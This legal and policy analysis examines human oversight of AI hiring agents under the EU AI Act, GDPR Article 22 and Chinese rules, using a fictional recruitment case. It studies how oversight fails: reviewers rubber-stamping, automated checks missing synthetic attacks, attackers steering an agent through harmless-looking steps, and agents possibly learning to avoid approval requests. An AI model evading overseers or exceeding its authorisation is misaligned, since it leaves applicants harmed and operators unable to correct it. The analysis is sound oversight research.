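Article 26 requires Maasvliet to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reopen an application doesn't have enough authority. A recruiter who has to supervise the agent on top of a full day of interviews probably doesn't have enough support.

Maasvliet can decide how to organise oversight, and Article 26 doesn't explicitly require anyone to be on duty at night. But Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is in use, and the agent is in use at 02:14. Maasvliet could run it only during office hours, or let it work overnight and hold the letters until morning. Holding the letters would delay them by a few hours but let a recruiter intervene before anything reaches applicants.

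Maasvliet must also monitor the agent according to Shortlane's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform both Shortlane and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. One complaint about a wrong web page may not trigger this duty. But if a check of past rejections showed that the search regularly confused people with the same name, Maasvliet could not keep using the agent while it waited for Shortlane's next update. Maasvliet could argue that switching off the search removes the risk, although the text requires it to suspend use of the system.

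Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe their oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system. The rule covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Other companies, such as a pump manufacturer, don't have to do an assessment.

A company that builds its own agent has both sets of duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent to sift CVs among the ways an organisation can become a provider. If Maasvliet made such an agent from a general office assistant, it would have to design the stop button and train the people who use it.

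### Does a person have to approve each action?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override the agent, but not that they confirm every output. Paragraph 5 does require confirmation for certain systems, which suggests that lawmakers left it out elsewhere on purpose. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) reported that the new rules would bar employers from using AI for the last step in hiring unless a qualified person takes part. The Act contains no such rule, and the August 2026 start date in the article had already moved to December 2027.

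There is a reasonable argument for a stricter reading. A recruiter can't decide "in any particular situation" to override the agent if she learns of the situation only after it is over. This is not a serious problem for actions that are easy to undo, because the Act also counts reversing an output as oversight. Maasvliet can reopen Duarte's application the next morning. But if the agent could also fill the vacancy, reopening her application would help her very little.

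The AI Act is best read as requiring no general approval gate. In practice, though, a person must be able to intervene before an action that could seriously harm someone and couldn't be undone. An approval gate or a delay with an alert would both allow that. The European Commission has announced guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and these could settle which actions need this safeguard.

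Article 2(11) also lets member states keep or introduce rules on AI that are more favourable to workers. A country could therefore require a human decision where the AI Act does not.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The newspaper's claim is closer to the truth under the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls this a general ban. The CJEU reads it the same way, so the ban protects Duarte even if she doesn't object.

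There are three exceptions. A company may leave a decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

None of the exceptions fits Duarte's rejection well. Consent must be free, and an applicant can hardly refuse an employer's conditions without risking the job. Dutch law has a general exception, but it excludes decisions based on profiling. The remaining exception is necessity. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, but Maasvliet had 140, which its recruiters could have read.

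The 02:14 rejection therefore probably breaches Article 22, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Even if the contract or consent exception applied, Maasvliet would have to let Duarte obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

### When a score is the decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having one organisation calculate a score and another act on it. The CJEU considered this arrangement in 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for details about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decisions, while it merely helped.

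The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The CJEU wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, a woman refused a loan could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain the score because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

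Duarte doesn't need this judgment, because software both scored and rejected her. It matters for employers who put a recruiter at the end of the process. If Maasvliet's recruiters rejected almost everyone below 6 because of the score, a court could treat the score as the decision, even though a person clicked "reject". *SCHUFA* could also apply directly to a supplier such as Shortlane if it scored technicians centrally and sold the scores to many employers who relied heavily on them, because it would then be in much the same position as the credit agency.

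The CJEU didn't say how often a recipient has to follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. A recruiter who almost always follows the score does so, and one who treats it as one factor among several probably doesn't. Between those cases, the best evidence is how often recruiters decide against the score, and why. An employer that never records this will find it hard to defend itself.

### What makes human involvement real

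Under the 2018 guidelines, a company can't avoid the ban in Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's results. For a decision to fall outside the ban, that person must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data.

For a rejection at Maasvliet, this means the recruiter needs to see the CV and the web page as well as the score, have enough time to read them, and be free to invite someone who scored 5.4. A screen with 131 names and an "approve all" button would fail this test, even if a senior manager pressed the button.

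Dutch judges have applied a similar standard. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether the recruiter really took this decision, while Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act concern whether she could have noticed a problem and stepped in. Maasvliet could therefore satisfy the AI Act with good alerts and a working stop button and still breach the GDPR because nobody considered Duarte's application.

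### The proposed change to Article 22

The data omnibus, a separate proposal from November 2025, would amend the GDPR. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the Commission's version would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also allow a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. EDRi warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and that human intervention could become a formality.

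The member states have moved away from part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. But the June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) still included the change to the necessity test. According to one of its recitals, a company may let software make a decision even when a human could also make it.

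That sentence would help Maasvliet considerably. Maasvliet's weakest point under the current law is that recruiters could have read the 140 applications. Under the June draft, this alone would no longer rule out the exception. Maasvliet would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract with the applicant, which is hard to argue when the decision is a rejection.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) expects that in February 2027 and notes that every line could still change. For now, the current Article 22 applies.

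### Platform workers

Unlike the AI Act, the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes the worker equivalent harm (Article 10). Software may flag a courier for suspected fraud, but a human must decide whether to suspend her account.

Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and these people must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal and other reprisals for doing so. Article 26 of the AI Act has no such protection, although an employer might well punish a recruiter for repeatedly overruling an expensive new system. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers.

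Under Article 11, a worker who disagrees with a decision can ask the platform to review it. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks and give adequate reasons. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

### China's three classes of decision

Paragraph 6 of the Agent Opinions, in the translation by Geopolitechs, calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

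- decisions that only the user may take;
- decisions for which the agent needs the user's authorisation;
- decisions that the agent may take on its own.

Users should also have the right to know what an agent does autonomously and the final say over it, and agents should not exceed what users have authorised. The final say extends to decisions left to the agent, so users should be able to control everything it does.

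The Opinions address agents more directly than Article 14, which doesn't divide an agent's actions into classes. But they impose no duties on companies and don't assign any particular action to a class. Geopolitechs lists the questions this leaves open, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files or email customers by itself. The Opinions also don't explain how a user can have the final say over an email that has already been sent.

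The word "authorisation" is just as open to interpretation. Maasvliet's HR manager gave the agent a general permission to email applicants. If that is enough, the agent stayed within its authority when it rejected Duarte. On a stricter view, permission to send emails doesn't include deciding who gets a job, so the agent exceeded its authority. The stricter view fits the document's aims better. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named unauthorised actions among the risks that come with agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions.

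### Whose final say?

The user of a recruitment agent is most naturally the employer, in this case Maasvliet. Read this way, paragraph 6 gives Maasvliet the right to know what the agent did and to reverse it. It gives no rights to an applicant in Suzhou, though he might expect the final say to protect him.

The official's examples help to explain this, because they include phone assistants and other personal agents, whose user is usually also the person harmed if something goes wrong. Someone whose phone agent books the wrong flight has good reason to use her final say, but Maasvliet has little reason to reverse a rejection that it never notices and that does it no harm. If the applicant had his own agent to find and apply for jobs, he would be the user of that agent, but still not of Maasvliet's.

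A person affected by a decision has to rely on the right under China's PIPL to refuse decisions made by software alone. EU law distinguishes more clearly between the people who oversee a system and the people it affects. Article 14 of the AI Act gives powers to people who work for the deployer in order to protect the health, safety and rights of anyone the system may affect.

### Chinese limits in particular fields

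China's ethics measures require expert review of some highly autonomous systems, probably including an agent that adjusts patients' insulin without a nurse. But the experts examine the development project, and nobody has to approve individual doses later. The review can therefore stop a badly designed agent, but it can't catch individual wrong decisions once a well-designed agent is in use.

The 2026 measures on human-like services require the provider to intervene if someone tells an AI companion that they intend to kill themselves. The draft published in December 2025 specified that a person had to take over the conversation. Intervention protects the user during the interaction, whereas the recruiter in Rotterdam is supposed to protect somebody who never sees the agent.

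China's limits are strictest in medicine. The 2022 rules on supervising online medical care prohibit AI software from substituting for a doctor or automatically generating prescriptions. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription. An agent could still collect symptoms before the appointment.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions that bar AI from replacing judges, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the ruling. Judges and other users may decide whether to use AI assistance and may stop using it at any time. The opinions are not legislation, but they come from the country's highest court, so judges have good reason to follow them.

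No comparable rule reserves hiring decisions for people in China.

### Sorting the recruitment agent's actions

The table applies EU and Chinese rules to the agent's main actions. The EU column covers the AI Act and the GDPR. The Chinese column is an estimate, because the Agent Opinions contain no such list.

| Action | Must a person decide under EU law? | Likely class under the Agent Opinions |
|---|---|---|
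| Open the CV | No | Left to the agent |
| Search the web for the applicant | No, but people must be able to notice wrong matches | Requires Maasvliet's authorisation |
| Score the applicant | No, unless the score in effect settles the outcome | Left to the agent |
| Reject everyone below the cut-off | Yes, unless an exception in Article 22 applies | Reserved to Maasvliet, or at least requires its authorisation |
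| Draft the letter | No | Left to the agent |
| Send the letter and close the application | No, if a person has already decided on the rejection | Requires Maasvliet's authorisation |
| Book an interview | Probably not | Requires Maasvliet's authorisation |

The entry for booking an interview is the least certain in the EU column. An invitation doesn't harm the person who receives it, but if there are only nine places, each automatic invitation may exclude somebody else.

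Maasvliet could use the same design in both cities. The agent would do everything up to the draft letter, then wait for a recruiter to open each application, see the score and the material behind it, and decide. In Rotterdam, this would take the rejection outside Article 22, provided the recruiter really considered the application. In Suzhou, it would give Maasvliet the final say before the letter goes out, and software alone would no longer decide on the application. On a morning like the one after Duarte's rejection, the recruiter would have up to 131 such decisions to make.

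## Can people oversee agents that act faster than they can check?

People can't carefully check every action of a busy agent, so they can oversee it only if the company decides in advance which actions need a person and gives that person enough time. Even the 131 decisions facing Maasvliet's recruiter would take her just over an hour at 30 seconds each, or almost eleven hours at five minutes each, which is closer to the time she needs to read a CV and a web page. Only the slower pace is likely to count as real human involvement under the GDPR, but the faster one will tempt a recruiter with other work to do.

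### Four forms of oversight

Companies can build oversight into an agent in four main ways, which they often combine. Each supports some of the abilities that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

| Form | Example at Maasvliet | Abilities it supports | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A recruiter reads each application before a rejection goes out | Interpreting and overriding | She approves without reading, or the harm happens before the gate |
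| Live monitoring with a stop control | A recruiter watches the agent work and can halt it | Monitoring and stopping | The agent acts before she understands what it is doing |
| Limits set in advance | The agent may not use web pages, and must ask if a score is close to the cut-off | Overriding and stopping, if the limits bring in a person | Nobody foresaw the situation |
| Review afterwards with reversal | A recruiter checks yesterday's rejections and reopens the wrong ones | Monitoring and reversing | Nobody can undo the action, or the review comes too late |

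*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) contrasts an approval gate with a switch, where the agent carries on unless a person intervenes. The difference matters most when nobody is monitoring the agent. The log of Ines Duarte's rejection shows 36 seconds between the draft and the letter. Even if Maasvliet had let its recruiters veto the letter during those 36 seconds, the letter would still have gone out, because no recruiter was signed in.

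For Baum and Laux, oversight is live if someone can intervene before an output takes effect, however long that takes. Holding the overnight letters until morning would therefore count, even though a recruiter would read them hours after the agent wrote them.

Approval gates also have weaknesses. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a large group of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that an agent may have broken a rule before it reaches the gate. For instance, by the time Maasvliet's agent asks to send a letter, it has already searched the web for the applicant. An attacker can also lead an agent to the gate through a series of harmless-looking steps. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat approval as one tool among several, and want a separate rule to determine when the agent must ask and what the reviewer sees.

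*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about limits set in advance. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the leader of a research group. Each meeting the agent declines may look reasonable, but together the refusals could cut a student off from supervision. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and occasional statistics would probably reveal the pattern too late. Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that the leader write down rules, priorities and conditions under which the agent must hand over to her. She would then compare the agent's actions with these instructions and revise them.

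This would have helped Duarte if Maasvliet had banned decisions based on unverified web pages. But a written limit alone doesn't let anyone override a particular decision, so it needs a gate or a switch as well. Baum and colleagues also present it as an addition to the other forms, and warn that documented rules and regular inspections can become oversight in appearance only.

A company could require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Reviewing so small a share would be manageable. But nearly half of the calls were for software development, where people can often restore an earlier version. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so a recruitment agent that sends emails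 all day could need approval more often.

### How many reviewers does it take?

Suppose an employment agency runs 80 copies of Shortlane's agent. Each takes 120 consequential actions an hour, such as emailing candidates, changing their records or booking interviews. Recruiters decide on rejections separately. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic works for any group of agents:

1. **Actions.** 80 agents × 120 actions = 9,600 actions an hour.
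2. **Checking everything.** At 30 seconds a check, one reviewer manages 120 actions an hour. The agency needs 80 reviewers, one for every agent.
3. **Checking a selection.** If software sends only the most suspicious 2% to people, they receive 192 actions an hour. That takes 1.6 reviewers.
4. **Errors caught.** If that 2% contains 70% of all errors and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they catch 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all errors.

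The other 58% of errors get through. Reviewers never see 30% of the errors because the software doesn't send them those actions, and they approve another 28%. Better training could reduce only the 28%.

The 1.6 is also a minimum, because it assumes that requests arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If the agents ran day and night, the agency would need seven or eight employees working 36-hour weeks to fill those 1.6 places, and more to cover holidays. Checking everything would take over 370 employees.

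The agency would have to measure the 70% and the 60%. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests ways to do this in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). An organisation can insert artificial errors and record how many the reviewers notice, which would test the 60%. It can also check a sample of past decisions, which would test the 70% if the sample included actions that the software had let through.

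The checklist gives a 10% sampling rate as an example. At that rate, the agency would need about 940 extra checks an hour and almost eight more reviewers, far more than the review itself requires. A smaller sample would need fewer reviewers but take longer to reveal how many errors the software misses. The checklist also recommends limiting the workload per shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during oversight. For one reviewer, 120 decisions an hour for a whole shift is probably too many.

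### Do people correct bad advice?

Experiments suggest that assuming reviewers catch 60% of errors may be optimistic. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

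The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

But even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations also review overrides, because recruiters can introduce their own bias when they correct the software. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

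People followed biased advice much more often in an experiment at the University of Washington, 90% of the time according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. One likely reason for the difference is that equal qualifications left participants little to weigh against the AI's advice, whereas applicants in the European experiment also differed in education, income and interview score.

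Working conditions and management can further weaken oversight. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they got. Job centre staff could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia, staff had to review automated welfare debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued.

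Explanations don't necessarily help either. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from software. When the advice was wrong but came with a simple explanation, they chose worse treatments. The two-sentence summary from Shortlane's scoring sub-agent could affect a recruiter similarly, because it makes a score of 5.4 look well founded.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green argued that the policies can then do harm by making faulty software look safe and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before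 relying on it. The later experiments support Green's first point, but they test particular designs and can't prove that all oversight fails.

### How users supervise coding agents

Coding agents ask for permission often, so they provide some of the best data on how people handle routine approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

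Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. At some point, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers also caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if it interrupts users less. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and a company's engineers might be more careful with their own database. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is a good reason to send reviewers fewer requests. If the agency's 80 reviewers caught 13.6% of all errors, they would do much worse than 1.6 reviewers who caught 60% of the errors in a well-chosen 2%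 of cases.

Users pay more attention to plans. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but approving a plan covers many actions at once, so people have more reason to read it. Maasvliet could have a recruiter approve the job criteria, the cut-off and the permitted sources before the agent opens any applications. The recruiter might well have questioned the web search at that point.

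In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. For example, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

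Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Among customers' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### May software do the checking?

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The check reviews each tool call and blocks those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

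The case for automated checks is that they don't get tired and can keep up with an agent. Anthropic also argues that a legal duty to approve every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

Article 14 leaves some room for using a second model to oversee the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes its requirement that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons", and a second model is not a natural person. Shortlane could build one into the agent as an oversight measure, to block suspicious letters or choose which cases a recruiter sees. But people at Maasvliet would still have to understand what both models do and be able to overrule and stop them.

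Baum and Laux similarly argue that an overseer doesn't have to take part in every decision but must be prepared and able to intervene. In their view, a well-designed switch can protect people better than having someone approve everything. But this approach can't help Maasvliet with rejections, because under Article 22 of the GDPR, a rejection that one model proposes and another approves is still a decision by software alone.

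The word "effectively" is also a reason not to rely on untested software. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. An employer can't assume that a check for dangerous computer commands would catch a page about the wrong Ines Duarte. If all 80 agents use the same check, a single blind spot affects all of them, whereas 80 reviewers would at least make different mistakes.

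*Regulating AI Agents* raises the more basic objection that Article 14 naively assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse its actions. It describes the difficulty fairly, but the duty still applies. Article 14 requires these abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so nobody has to watch every database query. If nobody can stop a high-risk agent before it does serious and permanent harm, the more natural conclusion is that its design doesn't comply.

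### Giving agents less freedom

Baum and colleagues argue that companies should postpone using a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it isn't possible yet. They doubt that current agents meet their conditions, such as people being able to inspect an agent's actions and change its instructions. They leave open whether using an agent without effective oversight would also breach Article 14, because that depends on the agent's risks, autonomy and context. In a 2025 paper that Anthropic cites, Mitchell and colleagues go further and oppose developing fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy.

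EDPS says in its checklist that a system isn't ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and that reviewers can't make up for its faults. For instance, if Maasvliet's recruiters had to reverse one in five rejections, Shortlane should fix the scoring before Maasvliet hires more recruiters.

Agents may also learn to get around their overseers. Nannini and colleagues connect this risk to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results. If approval requests slow a task down, training could reward an agent for avoiding them. Nannini and colleagues want companies to enforce limits on an agent's permissions outside the model. An instruction such as "ask before you reject anyone" is therefore weaker than software that blocks unapproved rejection letters.

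Restricting particular actions is more practical than either approving everything or banning autonomous agents. China's Agent Opinions similarly sort decisions by who may make them, though they don't bind companies. For Maasvliet, the most useful restriction is still requiring approval before rejections. The harness can enforce this at any hour without anyone having to stay alert, but Maasvliet has to find the eleven hours its recruiters need to decide.

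## Who is responsible when several companies' models, tools and agents work together?

The web page about the wrong Ines Duarte passed through the products of at least three companies before Maasvliet's agent rejected her. A search company returned it, Shortlane's software passed it on, and Corvane's model read it. Under the AI Act, the provider, here Shortlane, is responsible for the whole high-risk system, including the parts it bought from others. Chinese law assigns duties according to the service a company offers and has no equivalent of the provider role. Its courts usually ask who was at fault.

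### Duties along the supply chain

| Company | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Corvane | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it |
| Search and email companies | Suppliers of tools | Agree in writing with Shortlane on the information and help it needs |
| Shortlane | Provider of the high-risk system | Make the whole agent comply, and assess it before sale |
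| Maasvliet | Deployer | Follow the instructions, oversee the agent, keep the logs it controls and inform applicants |

If the search service often confuses people with the same name, Shortlane has to find a better service, add an identity check or remove the search. It also can't treat the scoring sub-agent as somebody else's product, because linked agents that jointly assess applicants count as one system. EU product liability law may let an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a component, but Shortlane still has these duties.

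### What the model supplier owes

When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the EU AI Act regulates the agent and the model separately, as Nannini and colleagues explain. The agent is an AI system, while the model falls under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

The duties for these models have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53, Corvane must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give companies such as Shortlane enough information to understand the model and meet their own obligations. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, Corvane must also evaluate the model, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

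This gives Shortlane less than it needs. The required information includes the model's architecture, the length of text it accepts and the origin of its training data. Corvane doesn't have to test whether the model scores technicians fairly, keep records of Shortlane's calls or explain a score of 5.4. Article 53 also doesn't require it to warn Shortlane before replacing one version of the model with another. Corvane can therefore meet every duty in the chapter on models even if its model is part of a recruitment agent that breaks the law.

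Training Corvane's model further on its own recruitment data would rarely make Shortlane the provider of a new model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than a recruitment company is likely to use.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) is supposed to fill the gap. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The European Parliament and Council added AI models to the list of supplies in July 2026, so the article now clearly covers Corvane. It applies to recruitment systems from December 2027.

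Shortlane should agree with Corvane on notice before a version changes, access to old versions for testing, and the records of its calls. It also needs the search company to tell it how the service matches names to pages. The duty binds both sides, so a supplier that refuses any such agreement is also in breach. But the article doesn't cover what happens if the two sides can't agree on terms. A small agent maker will probably have to accept a large model company's standard contract. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but these would be voluntary.

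Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. If Shortlane downloaded an open general-purpose model, it would still need a written agreement with the developer, which may never have heard of Shortlane. The model's licence is a written document, but few licences promise technical help.

The rule fits worst where an agent finds its own tools. Suppose Shortlane's agent can search an online directory and picks a "profile verifier" run by an unknown company, with which Shortlane has no contract. Article 25(4) covers tools "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, and the agent used this one. That weakens the argument that a company doesn't "supply" a tool for a system it knows nothing about. The article's exemption for open-source tools also doesn't cover an online service merely because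 it is free.

Shortlane gains little even on the first reading, because it remains responsible for the whole agent and would have to show that the agent is accurate and secure with a tool it has never tested. Shortlane should therefore let the harness call only tools from an approved list. Shared technical standards may make such lists easier to manage. Geopolitechs reports that an association launched by the Linux Foundation is working on protocols for function calling, identity and authorisation, with Huawei and Lenovo among its members. Shortlane could use such a protocol to identify the company that runs the verifier, but the protocol wouldn't oblige that company to help.

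### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) moves the provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does one of three things:

- **Puts its own name on a high-risk system.** If Maasvliet renamed the agent "MaasHire", it would become the provider without changing a line of code. It could agree by contract that Shortlane carries out the duties.
- **Substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk.** Suppose Maasvliet buys a scoring agent whose maker designed it to advise recruiters, then links it to an email agent that rejects everyone with a low score. Maasvliet has removed the recruiters on whom the maker's oversight measures relied, so it is probably now the provider of the combined system.
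- **Changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.** This includes general-purpose systems, such as an office assistant.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new one. The Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing.

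An exception applies if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documents.

### Can an instruction alone make an employer the provider?

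Suppose Maasvliet cancels Shortlane's agent and subscribes to a general office agent. A recruiter types, "Score these CVs against the job description and reject everyone below 6." She writes no code and changes no settings.

Maasvliet could say that typing an instruction is just using the product. The Act also defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, which a customer can't change. If every unusual instruction created a new provider, millions of office workers could unintentionally make their employers providers.

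The stronger reading is that the third case in Article 25(1), a change of purpose, doesn't require new code, because the second case already covers technical changes. If it did, it would miss the easiest way to repurpose a language model, which is to leave the code alone and use it for something else. Applicants would then be screened by a system that no company had assessed for that use. A court might still treat a single question about one CV differently from regular screening, but the text doesn't make this distinction.

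Who the provider is also depends on what the seller has told its customers.

| How the seller presents the agent | Provider of the screening system | Help Maasvliet can demand |
|---|---|---|
| For any office task, without consistently excluding high-risk uses | The seller, if the Commission's draft guidelines are right | The instructions for use that every deployer gets |
| For a narrow task such as booking travel, without mentioning high-risk uses | Maasvliet | Documentation, known faults and access for testing |
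| For office tasks, with high-risk uses clearly excluded | Maasvliet | None under Article 25 |

In the last case, Maasvliet would have to write technical documentation for software whose inner workings it can't see, and the seller wouldn't have to help. A pump manufacturer could hardly do this, so the exception deters employers, but only those that know about it. Maasvliet should ban CV screening with its office agent and, if possible, block the agent's access to the folder where applications arrive.

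### When does a changed agent need a new assessment?

The provider must assess the system again after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For a recruitment agent, Shortlane does this assessment itself, without an outside body.

A recital in the original Act treats the "significant change" that ends the exemption for older systems as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". One such change could therefore end the exemption for an agent that Shortlane first sells in 2026. Shortlane couldn't argue that it had planned the change in the agent's assessment, because an exempt agent has never gone through one.

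Agents can change in several ways without anyone deciding to modify them:

- **Model updates.** If Shortlane requests Corvane's model by its general name, an update can alter every score overnight. Article 25(1) also covers third parties that modify a system, so one could argue that Corvane becomes the provider of the recruitment agent. That would be an odd result for a company that may not know the agent exists. It makes more sense to attribute the change to Shortlane, which could have requested a fixed version and tested the next one before switching.
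- **New tools.** Replacing one calendar with another probably changes nothing important. Adding a service that infers personality from an applicant's writing gives the agent a new kind of evidence and new ways to discriminate.
- **Memory.** Suppose the agent remembers whom recruiters invite. After three months it gives lower scores to graduates of one technical college, because recruiters rarely chose them. Nobody can name the day on which the agent changed.

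The definition concerns changes to the AI system, which includes the memory. This weakens any argument by Shortlane that memory isn't learning because the model itself stays the same.

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. A description such as "the agent adapts to customer preferences" shouldn't be enough, since it would cover almost anything. Shortlane could specify that memory may affect the order in which recruiters see applications but not the scores. For model updates, it could set a maximum change in the results on a fixed set of test CVs.

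### Can a drifting agent comply at all?

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act. The Act supports this conclusion in four steps:

1. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifetime, not just on the day of sale.
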